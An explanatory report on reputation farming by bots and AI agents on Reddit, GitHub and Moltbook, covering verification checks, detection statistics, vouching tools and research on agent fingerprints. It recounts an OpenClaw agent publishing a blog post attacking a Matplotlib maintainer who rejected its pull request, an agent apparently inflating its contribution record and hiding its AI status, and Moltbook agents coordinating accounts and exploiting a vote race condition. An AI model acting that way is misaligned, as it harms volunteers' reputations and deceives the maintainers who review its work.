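The simplest explanation is that most of the 49 accounts belong to enthusiasts. People who love a brand mention it often and reply when strangers ask what to buy. If so, their ordinary histories are expected, and the analysis cannot show how well age filters work against farmed accounts, because it may not include any. If some of the accounts are paid, their age and breadth of interests would not have identified them. In either case, a moderator who suspected these accounts would learn little from checking how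 old they were or where else they posted.

Vijeh's method would also miss the accounts that an age filter is best at catching. It leaves out anyone with fewer than ten comments, which means most throwaway accounts and probably many that Reddit banned early. An age limit of one year would have blocked the UI Bakery accounts, but the price difference was only 46 cents, so the operator would probably have bought older ones instead. Checks on age and history can still remove careless operators with little effort, but they are poor evidence that a long-standing account is independent.

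### Human checks for suspected accounts

On 25 March 2026 Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to show that a person was behind them. The company said in *Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)* that permitted bots would carry an "App" label, and that it might check automated or suspicious accounts but would not verify everyone. One signal that can trigger a check is how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to Powered by AI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new ‘human verification’ requirements*, a copy of a TechCrunch article. Reddit may restrict an account that fails a check.

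Reddit also planned to use comments accusing an account of being a bot, PPC Land reported. This could help in forums whose regulars know each other well. It would help less where the rules discourage such accusations, as those of r/ChangeMyView seem to, and marketers could abuse it by accusing genuine critics.

A user can pass the check with a passkey (a login credential stored on a device), Apple's Face ID or World ID (a proof-of-personhood service). Reddit asks for government identification where the law requires it. A passkey or a face scan can show that someone was holding the device, but not that this person wrote the posts or controls only one account. One marketer with a phone could presumably pass the check for one account after another, as in Douceur's one-at-a-time tests. The check is most useful against software that runs without supervision, because a person has to step in for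 every account that Reddit flags.

Reddit later clarified its rule against breaking the site to prohibit creating accounts "through automated or 'agentic' means". An operator may still post from a single automated account if it carries the label and follows the other rules. The rule addresses the Sybil problem by distinguishing one disclosed bot from dozens of secret ones, but Reddit can enforce it only if it notices that the accounts belong to the same operator.

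Reddit could not realistically ignore bots. Digg, a would-be competitor, had shut down just before Reddit announced the checks because it could not control the bots on its site.

### Model-based detection and the 2026 figures

In a post on 6 July 2026, Reddit described a second line of defence that uses large language models to find coordinated behaviour its older systems missed. The company said it examines signals from the moment someone creates an account, "to stop suspicious actors before they ever get the chance to post". It reported that its automated systems caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that Reddit blocked 23 million views of spam a day and revoked nearly two million inauthentic votes.

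Reddit also reported that users saw 20 per cent less spam, but news outlets disagree about the baseline. The Star, which carried Bloomberg's report, and Social Media Today both say the fall was from the same period a year earlier, while Engadget says it was from the previous three months. The year-on-year comparison is more likely, since two outlets give it. The difference is large, because a fall of 20 per cent every quarter would cut exposure to spam by nearly 60 per cent in a year.

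Under either reading, the figure covers only spam that Reddit has recognised. A planted recommendation that nobody identifies is counted as an ordinary comment, so exposure to the most convincing promotion could have grown while the measured total fell. The amount of spam caught each day can rise either because detection improves or because there is more spam. Reddit attributes the increase to better tools rather than to a meaningful rise in spam, but it has not published an estimate of total spam that would let outsiders check.

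Two older cases give a rough idea of how much Reddit misses, because the accounts involved were later identified. In 2018 Reddit banned 944 accounts tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency, an organisation that ran political influence campaigns. According to Novaknown, 282 of them had earned karma, and Reddit's routine moderation had removed 145 of those, or 51 per cent, before the investigation began. The filters caught 62 per cent of the Zurich accounts. Both figures predate the 2026 systems, and the Russian one may be too high because the investigation could also have missed accounts. But they suggest that a large minority of a hidden operation's accounts got through in the past.

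Reddit has not said how many genuine users its systems wrongly flag, but even a small error rate could affect many people. Users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day. If a filter wrongly removed one genuine contribution in a thousand, it would remove about 12,000 a day, nearly half the 25,000 that Reddit reports catching. The true rate may be much lower, but outsiders cannot tell from the number of removals.

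Removing two million votes a day hurts people who buy upvotes or vote for themselves from other accounts. At two cents each, replacing all those votes would cost $40,000 a day, though many of them may never have been for sale. The removals do not affect the karma that the UI Bakery accounts seem to have earned from real readers who liked cat pictures. Banning accounts has a similar limit. Reddit removes about 100,000 a day, according to the TechCrunch report that Novaknown cites, and at nine cents each, a farmer could replace that many for less than $10,000. The farmer's main loss is the karma on the accounts, so it matters whether Reddit bans them before or after they have earned it.

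### The work that moderators do

Volunteer moderators still do much of the content removal on Reddit. The Star reports that they removed more than 52 per cent of the posts and comments taken down from July to December 2025. According to Reddit's figures, that was over 81 million out of 154 million. The total includes content that users deleted themselves, so the moderators' share of what Reddit and its moderators removed must be higher.

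Automated tools that moderators had set up handled 68.6 per cent of these removals. People made the remaining 25 million or so by hand, nearly 140,000 a day. Most of these probably had nothing to do with marketing, because moderators also remove posts that are off-topic or badly formatted. Even so, the volume suggests that volunteers have little time to study the history of a plausible account that mentions a brand.

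In 2025, Reddit introduced a privacy feature that lets users hide their past posts, and moderators noticed bot farms using it to avoid detection, according to PPC Land. A moderator who could once have spotted a run of cat pictures followed by a product post may now find an empty profile. Honest users also have good reasons to hide their history, such as past posts about their health or employer, so a hidden profile is not strong evidence of abuse.

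In October 2026 Reddit announced its latest measure, which would require people to log in to browse the site. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave unauthorised scraping and automated traffic as a key reason. *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse* (Gach, 2026) presents the change as a loss for ordinary visitors. The login requirement might make it harder for unlicensed AI companies to collect Reddit's content, but it would not stop promotional accounts from posting. It could even create new customers for account sellers, since scrapers would need accounts as well.

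### The case for checking everyone

Novaknown criticises Reddit for checking only accounts it already suspects. In one quarter of 2026, Reddit earned $847 million of its $895 million revenue from advertising next to what it calls human conversation, and it earns that money whether or not the conversation is genuine. Novaknown also argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed the check, because each had a researcher behind it and Reddit's rules allow people to write with AI. This is probably right, but it is as much an objection to the check itself as to limiting it to suspected accounts. The researchers could have passed a universal check too, unless it also prevented one person from holding several accounts.

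Huffman told TechCrunch in March that Reddit aimed to confirm that there was a person behind an account, "not who that person is". The company has taken a similar position in Australia, where it asked the High Court to review a law that bars under-16s from social media, partly because the law forces adults through what Reddit calls intrusive and potentially insecure verification. Many people use Reddit because they can ask about an illness or an abusive partner without giving their name, and a check on every account might drive some of them away even if Reddit never learned who they were.

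Checking every account, rather than only those that look suspicious, would make account farms more expensive to run because somebody would have to pass the check for each account. The increase would depend on whether one person could pass repeatedly. A strict limit of one account per person would be more effective, but marketers could still pay real people to recommend their products, as the moderators of r/Biohackers suspect some already do.

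## AI agents building contributor records on GitHub

Maintainers have to maintain the code they merge, so a contributor record on GitHub should be harder to farm than karma. But AI agents now write code that maintainers are willing to merge. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started over 40 per cent of all pull requests on the platform in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. Most of these presumably came from developers using agents on their own projects, where nobody has to win a stranger's trust.

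Trust matters more in open-source projects, which publish their code and often accept changes from outsiders. A few volunteers may maintain a project that thousands of companies use in their products. If the volunteers merge a harmful change, it can reach all the software that depends on the project. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack.

### Kai Gritun's first two weeks

On 1 February 2026, somebody opened a GitHub account under the name Kai Gritun. By the middle of the month, the account had submitted 103 pull requests across 95 project repositories, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). These led to 23 commits, or recorded changes, in 22 projects. The development tool Nx, a plugin for the code checker ESLint, and a software kit from the internet company Cloudflare were among the projects that had merged its work or were still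 considering it.

The Kai Gritun account attracted attention because it emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database called PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. The account introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent", cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", a free tool for running an AI agent on one's own computer, and offered to work on open issues in Lawson's projects. Its GitHub profile did not mention that it was an agent, so maintainers who had received only a pull request could not have learned this there.

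The email's claim about OpenClaw is hard to reconcile with Socket's figures. If 23 commits were spread across 22 projects, no project can have accepted more than two, so OpenClaw cannot have accepted six. Socket may have missed some of the work, or the agent may have inflated its record. Lawson could check because GitHub activity is public, but a busy maintainer might accept the number without checking.

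Maintainers had accepted only about 22 per cent of the pull requests when Socket counted them, although others were still open. A reputation farmer can tolerate a low success rate because the agent's principal loses very little when an attempt fails. Maintainers lose more because they spend time reviewing the pull requests. If each review took 15 minutes, an illustrative figure, the 103 pull requests would have taken them nearly 26 hours.

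Kai Gritun also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw. Socket concluded from this that the agent was farming reputation, since a list of well-known projects would make the service look more credible. This is plausible, but the motive remains uncertain because nobody has publicly identified who is behind the agent. CSO Online did not report any action by GitHub against the account.

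Nobody reported malicious code in any of Kai Gritun's changes. Human reviewers had approved the merged ones, and Socket acknowledged that "open source got improvements". Socket sells tools that block malicious open-source packages, so it has a commercial interest in making developers worry about supply chain attacks. This is a reason to doubt its predictions more than its figures, because outsiders could check the figures against the account's public activity.

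### Padded records and the XZ Utils backdoor

GitHub users can also build an impressive record without writing any code. In June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, warned maintainers about accounts that were commenting on or approving long-closed pull requests. GitHub added the approval to the account's activity feed, so a stranger appeared to have approved a merged change to a famous project (Gooding, 2024, *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*, Socket blog).

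This is fabricated reputation, because nobody on the project approved of anything the account had done. It is also fairly easy to prevent. Pursell (2024), who warned of the practice in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, advised maintainers to lock old discussions, which existing tools can do automatically. Some users asked GitHub to stop counting such reviews in its contribution statistics. Neither step would affect an account like Kai Gritun, whose record consisted of changes that maintainers wanted.

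Pursell did not know whether anyone had used a padded record in an attack. Other spam in 2024 had more ordinary motives. Gooding mentions job seekers who flooded the Express.js project with pull requests in February, and spam connected to the cryptocurrency project tea.xyz in March.

Maintainers had good reason to be nervous, however. In March 2024 an engineer had accidentally discovered a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in, in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. The developer who planted it, known as Jia Tan, had spent more than two years doing useful work for the project and had become a maintainer. During that time, other accounts with almost no history had pressed the overworked original maintainer to share control. Investigators suspect that these accounts were part of the same operation, which would make the operation a small Sybil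 attack as well as an abuse of earned reputation. According to CSO Online, many suspect a state was behind it.

Socket argued that Kai Gritun's success shows an attacker could now build a reputation like Jia Tan's in far less time, but the comparison goes too far. Jia Tan gained the power to publish new versions of XZ Utils by working closely with that one project for years. Kai Gritun got one or two changes into each of 22 projects, and none is reported to have given it commit access. A record like this might make a good first impression, but maintainers usually hand over control only to someone they have worked with for a while.

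Agents could still reduce the human effort needed for attacks like the one on XZ Utils. Jia Tan's work took a skilled person years and compromised one project. An operator could assign an agent to each of several hundred neglected projects and have them all contribute at once, just as a karma farmer can age many Reddit accounts in parallel. Each attempt might take as long as before, but the operator would need only a few to succeed.

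### An agent's attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

An agent can also damage someone else's reputation. On 10 February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, created ten days earlier according to Longterm Wiki, proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request because the project was not accepting submissions from AI agents. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it in a comment on the pull request. "This is ego and insecurity, not project protection," it wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. It posted an apology the next day. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, and called the project a kind of "social experiment".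 In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent had acted on its own, 20 per cent that the operator had directed it, and 5 per cent that a person had only pretended to be an agent. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account stopped being active. The agent's comment received 245 thumbs down and seven thumbs up, but anyone who found the blog post by searching for Shambaugh's name would not have seen that reaction.

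### How reviewers judge AI-written changes

Reviewers say they trust AI-written changes less than human-written ones. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (October 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

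| Response | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| The size of the change affects initial trust | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Tests of the risky parts are the usual basis for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is the usual basis for approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
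| Would block a change if one part remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a main reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65 per cent of respondents gave AI-written changes a lower trust rating than human ones, while 11 per cent gave them a higher one. The prompter's expertise affected initial trust for 57.5 per cent of respondents, while the AI tool's reputation affected it for 32.3 per cent. Reviewers seem to want someone who understands the change and will maintain it after the merge. One respondent complained that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to", so the reviewer has to work out alone why something looks odd.

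Tests are one of the few things a reviewer can check mechanically. Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written changes than for human ones, but less likely to treat them as enough. An agent often writes the tests along with the code, and several respondents described such tests as superficial.

Rahman's group also concluded that reviewers give less weight to an author's track record when AI wrote the change, but the survey cannot really show this. For human-written changes, 77.9 per cent of respondents said the author's track record affects their trust, but the questionnaire did not offer that option for AI-written changes. It therefore remains unclear whether a long list of merged pull requests would reassure reviewers who knew an agent had earned it.

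An undisclosed AI agent can benefit from a track record because reviewers who think they are dealing with a person will judge its changes as they would a person's, and most reviewers say a person's track record matters. Kai Gritun told one maintainer by email that it was an AI agent but did not disclose this on its GitHub profile. The omission matters because it left other maintainers to apply the more trusting standard they use for people.

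The survey measures what reviewers say they do, and their behaviour may differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes labelled as the work of either a person or AI. The experiment found no statistically supported effect of the label on acceptance, but more complicated code made developers more likely to accept incorrect changes. These results suggest that stated distrust may not lead to many more rejections, though they do not refute the survey, because the experiment used short revisions rather than full pull requests from strangers.

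The people who responded may also have had stronger opinions than those who did not. The researchers collected nearly 3,900 developers' email addresses and advertised the survey on LinkedIn but received only 261 responses.

### Fingerprints of coding agents

Reviewers can be stricter with agents only if they recognise them. Some agents leave a signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a link to the tool's website. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) used these signatures to identify 2.8 million agent-written pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It set aside another 1.7 million candidates, 38 per cent of the total, mostly because the only evidence was the name of a branch (a separate working copy of the code), which users can choose. A principal who wants to hide an agent can also delete the signature, so this method mainly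 finds agents that nobody has tried to hide.

Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, looked for patterns that might identify an agent even without a signature. The study used 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Ghaleb trained a model on 41 features of each pull request, such as the length of its description, the number of files it changed and the density of comments in the code. Ghaleb then tested whether the model could identify the agent behind pull requests that were not in the training data.

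The model identified which agent had made each pull request with an F1 score of 97.2 per cent. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's guesses for an agent that were right, with recall, the share of that agent's pull requests that the model found. The overall score is weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, and Codex accounted for 65 per cent of the data. If each agent counts equally, the average falls to about 89 per cent. Claude Code, with only 458 pull requests, was the hardest to identify. The model found 57 per cent of its pull requests and attributed most of the rest to Devin.

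A more serious problem for maintainers is that the model cannot tell an agent's work from a person's, because every pull request in the study came from an agent already labelled in the dataset. The model can only distinguish between agents such as Codex and Copilot, so it would attribute a change that a beginner wrote by hand to one of the five agents in the study. It would also misattribute work by any other agent, including one running on OpenClaw. Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use the model to flag likely AI-generated pull requests, but it would first need to be tested on human work. The paper leaves tests on pull requests that people submit under their own names to future work.

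The fingerprints may also be easy to change. The most useful feature was how often an agent wrote multi-line commit messages, and whoever runs the agent could change that with a single instruction. Ghaleb expects few people to do this. That may be right about developers who just don't mention that they used AI, but a reputation farmer would have a stronger motive to hide it.

Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the tool, not the person directing it. Thousands of unrelated developers use Codex, so two accounts with the same habits may belong to different people. Fingerprinting could help a project enforce a rule about AI use, but it would do little to expose a Sybil attack.

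### Bans, disclosure rules and limits on pull requests

Few popular projects on GitHub seem to have written rules about AI contributions. A study by Hora and Robbes, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found such policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of these policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required a human to be involved and 51 per cent required disclosure. The typical policy therefore accepts AI-written code as long as a person takes responsibility for it, which is close to what the surveyed reviewers said they wanted.

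A rule requiring contributors to disclose AI use relies on them to tell the truth. It may still be useful, because it gives honest contributors clear instructions and gives maintainers a reason to remove anyone they catch lying. According to Axios, some projects ban people who submit bad AI-generated reports of security flaws. Bans work best against accounts with a record worth keeping, because someone with a two-week-old account can open another one.

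The data-transfer program curl used to pay people who reported security flaws, but its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. He closed the scheme and, after a month, began accepting reports again without paying for them. This should discourage people who only wanted money, but it may not discourage those who want a credited discovery for their public record, since an accepted report can still provide one.

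GitHub has given maintainers more control over who may contribute. In February 2026, it began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from existing collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it added a similar restriction for issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for new features (GitHub, *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026).

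In the same month, GitHub introduced a milder control that lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at one time (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Contributors who reach the limit must wait for a decision on a pull request or close one before they can open another. Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub extended the feature so that an organisation could set one limit for all its projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

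These limits would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, which opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories. Even a limit of one per repository, in force everywhere, would have blocked at most eight of them. GitHub acknowledged this weakness in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* and said it was exploring controls that work across repositories. The existing limits are better suited to the problem that the package manager Homebrew described, in which enthusiastic users submit many similar changes to the same project.

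GitHub also plans to let contributors bypass the limit automatically if they have an old enough account, belong to the organisation or have already had a pull request merged in the same project. Account age is as weak a signal here as it is on Reddit. An earlier merged pull request is better evidence because somebody on the project approved it. However, Kai Gritun would have qualified in 22 projects within two weeks.

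AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, relies more on checks of the code itself. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT's maintainers wrote instructions for visiting agents, including a rule that tests must cover 80 per cent of the project's server code. Pull requests must pass the required checks before they can be merged. An account's history does not help them pass, so there is little to gain from farming a history. Nicholas Tindle, an engineer at AutoGPT, said the project now almost never receives pull requests that do not work, though many do not fit its plans. But tests like these are designed to catch mistakes and would probably miss a carefully hidden backdoor.

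AutoGPT also requires each contributor to sign a legal agreement through a web browser, and closes the pull request if nobody has signed within a week. Tindle uses this to detect humans, because most agents lack access to a browser logged in to GitHub. Like the passkey checks on Reddit, a signature shows that a person was involved at some point, but not that the person read the code or has only one account. The check may also stop working as principals give their agents wider access to browsers.

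### Vouching for contributors

Some projects now require a personal introduction. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that blocks strangers until somebody on the project has approved them. In *Vouch*, Hashimoto (mitchellh, 2026) argued that contributing to a project used to take enough effort to keep out many unqualified people. AI tools have removed that barrier by making it trivial to produce plausible but very poor contributions.

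Each project that uses Vouch keeps a list of approved usernames in a text file. When someone opens a pull request, the software checks the list for their username and can close the pull request automatically if it is missing. A collaborator vouches for someone by posting a comment that contains the word "vouch" and the person's username, and the software then updates the list. A collaborator can withdraw the vouch with an "unvouch" comment in the project's discussion area. A harsher option, "denounce", keeps the username on the list but marks it as blocked, with a reason if the collaborator gives one. Each project decides what people must do to earn a vouch and what they may do once they have it.

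Vouch largely avoids the weakness that Douceur identified, in which each fake identity helps to admit the next. By default, only collaborators with certain permissions can vouch, so a collaborator who is fooled once lets in one bad contributor, who cannot then bring in anyone else.

This protection weakens when projects share their lists. Vouch lets a project import other projects' decisions, so someone who has earned trust in one project can contribute to others without starting again. A reputation farmer would then need to convince only the least careful project in the group. Denunciations can spread the same way, and a mistaken one could shut an honest person out of several projects.

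In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, another developer, rosslazer, described a program that collects the public vouch lists and calculates a rating for each user, giving more weight to vouches from projects with more stars. The next step was to let projects use the rating to approve contributors automatically. This would save maintainers time, but it would also bring back the kind of trust threshold that Vouch was meant to replace. Farmers could look for popular projects with lenient maintainers, or set up their own projects and vouch for their accounts there, although the weighting should limit the second method.

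Vouching works best against strangers who send large numbers of careless contributions. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, because any maintainer would have vouched for a contributor with such a long record of useful work. A vouch also belongs to an account, and the account's owner can hand it to an agent the next day without anyone on the project knowing. Like other privileges earned through good conduct, a vouch depends on the holder continuing to behave well.

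### The cost to honest newcomers

All these measures also make contributing harder for honest newcomers. GitHub says that most contributions are made in good faith. Rahman and colleagues review a study by Pinto and colleagues, which found that casual contributors made up 49 per cent of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made less than 2 per cent of the commits. A maintainer who excludes casual contributors would lose little code at first. The larger loss may come years later, if people who would have become regular contributors never get started.

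Newcomers may already be having less success getting pull requests merged. Rahman's group also cites research by Afroz and colleagues, who studied 294 repositories and found that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18 per cent lower than they estimated it would have been without AI-generated contributions. However, some of these contributors may be agents, or people submitting poor AI-written code, and their rejected pull requests would lower the merge rate even if maintainers treated careful beginners as before.

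Some of the measures, however, exclude careful beginners. Critics of GitHub's February settings complained that they effectively blocked outside contributions, according to Digital Today's *GitHub limits pull requests to curb low quality code in AI era*. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, considered admitting contributors by account age or number of previously merged pull requests. Its *Extracting Signal from the Noise* said such rules might work but warned that losing newcomers would be a serious drawback. If every project required previously merged pull requests, beginners would have nowhere to start.

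A limit of one or two open pull requests would seldom hinder beginners, because someone preparing a first contribution rarely needs to have several under review at once. Vouching is a bigger obstacle. People who are shy or unsure of their English may find it harder to introduce themselves than to write the code, whereas an agent can send a polite introduction to every project it finds.

Maintainers can also judge newcomers by how they take part in the review. Respondents to the survey said they pay more attention to this participation than to the person's profile alone when a newcomer submits AI-written code. This test is fair to honest beginners, because answering questions about a change is part of learning to contribute. But agents can answer questions too. When the Matplotlib agent told its operator about comments on its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like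 "you respond, dont ask me".

Agents may also take the work that projects set aside for beginners. Willison (2026) noted that the Matplotlib agent had chosen a task labelled "Good first issue". Maintainers use this label for small, well-described tasks, which are also easy for an agent. They could often finish such a task faster than they could guide a newcomer through it, but they leave it open so that someone can learn from it. If an agent does the work, the project gets the small improvement without gaining a new contributor.

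Projects could keep small first tasks open to unknown people while being much stricter about commit access. A contributor's record matters little for a small change, which a reviewer can read in full, but far more when a project decides whether to let someone change the code without review. Few newcomers would mind waiting for that access.

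## Karma on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

On Reddit and GitHub, AI agents earn their reputation from people. On Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Its karma scores offer an unusual chance to see how agents rate one another, but weak controls on accounts make it hard to know which votes came from agents acting on their own.

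### How agents join, post and vote

Moltbook copies Reddit's voting and its topic communities, which it calls submolts. As on Reddit, karma is upvotes minus downvotes, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research* (2026).

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, the tool that also ran the Matplotlib agent. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a University of Passau study, describes how an agent joins. The agent registers with a single request to Moltbook's server, and a person then claims it by confirming an email address and posting on X. The agent also adds Moltbook to the tasks it runs on a timer. At each check-in it downloads an instruction file, heartbeat.md, and follows the steps, so Moltbook can change what thousands of agents do by editing that file. In the early weeks the steps were to read the feed and perhaps comment or write a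 post. Agents checked in every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February.

Meta bought the site on 10 March for an undisclosed sum, and it is still running, but registrations have almost stopped. The number of listed agents rose only 1.5 per cent between 3 March and 6 June, from 2,852,409 to 2,895,874, and people had verified only 206,839 of them. Most registered agents have apparently never written anything. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 that had posted or commented by 29 March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) found about 185,000. The second dataset contains over 4 million posts, compared with 2.4 million in the first, so few of the later posts seem to have come from newcomers.

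### An open database and unlimited registration

At the end of January, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that such a key is normally harmless, but Moltbook had not set the rules that restrict what its holder can do. Anyone with the key could read agents' login tokens and use them to post as any agent on the site. They could also change the data, which the researchers proved by rewriting an existing post. Moltbook blocked further changes about three hours after the researchers first made contact.

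Wiz did not try to alter votes or karma, but warned that the open database put the integrity of both in doubt. Nobody has shown that anyone tampered with them. One exposed record belonged to an agent called KingMolt, which had 502,223 karma and 18 followers. The combination is strange, but tampering is only one possible explanation.

The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple script could create millions. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the company, said on X that a single agent had registered about 500,000 accounts. If the 1.5 million included them, one person's test made up about a third of the site's advertised population.

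Wiz concluded that people were operating fleets of bots, with an average of 88 agents per owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found that all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent. They believed this ruled out bot farms.

The difference probably comes from agents that nobody has claimed. The average of 88 is the number of all registered agents divided by the number of owners, and it includes unclaimed agents, which have no recorded owner. The 17,000 owners may have claimed little more than one agent each, and a few scripts may have registered most of the rest. The Passau researchers could count only agents with a linked X account.

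The conclusion about bot farms is still too strong, because one person can open many X accounts. About 71 per cent of the linked X accounts had a default picture and no description. Moltbook's copy of the profiles may have been incomplete, but a Sybil attacker who opened a new X account for each agent would leave the same pattern.

### Puppet accounts and impossible scores

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of shared control among 27,269 agents that were active in the site's first nine days. They found signs of coordination in 3,734 of them, or 13.7 per cent. These agents had similar names, were active at the same times or posted duplicate text. One group of names included 141 numbered variants. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same message 2,411 times to claim units of a cryptocurrency.

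None of these signs proves common ownership. Unrelated owners might copy the same cryptocurrency message, for example, and this kind of search would miss an operator who gave each agent a different name, schedule and style. The 13.7 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low.

The highest scores are harder to explain without manipulation. A post titled "NUCLEAR WAR" had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every active agent in the data. Someone could have registered silent accounts in bulk and used them to vote. Agents could also have exploited a flaw that one called CircuitDreamer described on the site, with working code that sent 50 vote requests at once. If the server accepts several requests before it has recorded the first, one agent's vote counts many times.

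Three of the four highest-scoring posts came from accounts called SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, independently found that these three accounts and another, WinWard, had flooded the site with comments. The four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments in Li's data, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person controlled all four, although their comments varied enough to leave some doubt.

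Moltbook's instructions had limited each agent to 100 comments a day since 31 January. The four accounts wrote more than 118,000 comments on 5 February, so the server cannot have enforced that limit on them. Their share of comments then fell to 0.5 per cent, which Li attributes to action by the platform.

The inflated votes may also have disappeared. The most popular post in the Passau data, which runs to 9 March, had only 7,858 upvotes. Moltbook may have removed the inauthentic votes, as Reddit routinely does, or the Passau researchers' software may have missed the posts that received them. But some of the karma seems to have remained. The top account in the data had 235,000 karma and only four posts. Even if each post had received 7,858 upvotes, together they would account for less than 32,000 karma.

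Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the highest-karma accounts as "externally allocated", meaning their karma did not come from taking part in the network. The researchers do not show who allocated it. Karma left over from repeated votes or deleted posts would look the same in their data, and so would karma changed directly in the open database.

Moltbook's later controls had mixed results. From 8 February, a new agent could make no more than three posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to four. The limit clearly worked on individual accounts, but unlike a limit per principal, an operator can get around it by opening more accounts. On 25 February the site began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before a post became visible. The puzzle is meant to keep people out, the reverse of proof of personhood, and it does not stop one principal's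 agents from solving it repeatedly. The share of posts that the site marked as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent over the following week, but Moltbook had also relaxed its rules on following other agents, so the puzzle may not be the cause.

### How much people directed the agents

An agent's owner can also tell it what to post. Li tried to estimate how often this happened from the timing of posts. An agent that only follows its timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is zero for perfectly even gaps. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9 per cent fell in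 between.

Moltbook shut down for 44 hours after the database leak and reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing. This fits the idea that agents with irregular timing have more attentive owners, though it is only a partial test.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, though, because the instruction file did not tell them to post at every check-in. Suppose an agent checks in at perfectly even intervals and posts with probability *p* each time. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is then

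$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

Such an agent would count as autonomous only if it posted at more than three check-ins out of four. If it posted at one in ten, the value would be about 0.95, even if its owner never touched it. The shutdown and the switch to half-hourly check-ins also fell within Li's 14 days of data. Both would make an autonomous agent's gaps more uneven and could push some agents' values above 1.

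Irregular timing can also come from a script. Of the 100 most active agents in the Passau data, 99 had irregular timing, with bursts of actions often less than a second apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues took these bursts as a sign of automation, because no person could act so fast. People presumably wrote the scripts, so human direction was probably common on Moltbook, but no reliable percentage can be calculated from the timing of posts.

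### How agents used their votes

Weak account controls can explain huge scores at the top but not why most contributions got no votes, which depends more on how the agents vote. The Passau researchers collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Total upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
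| Total downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

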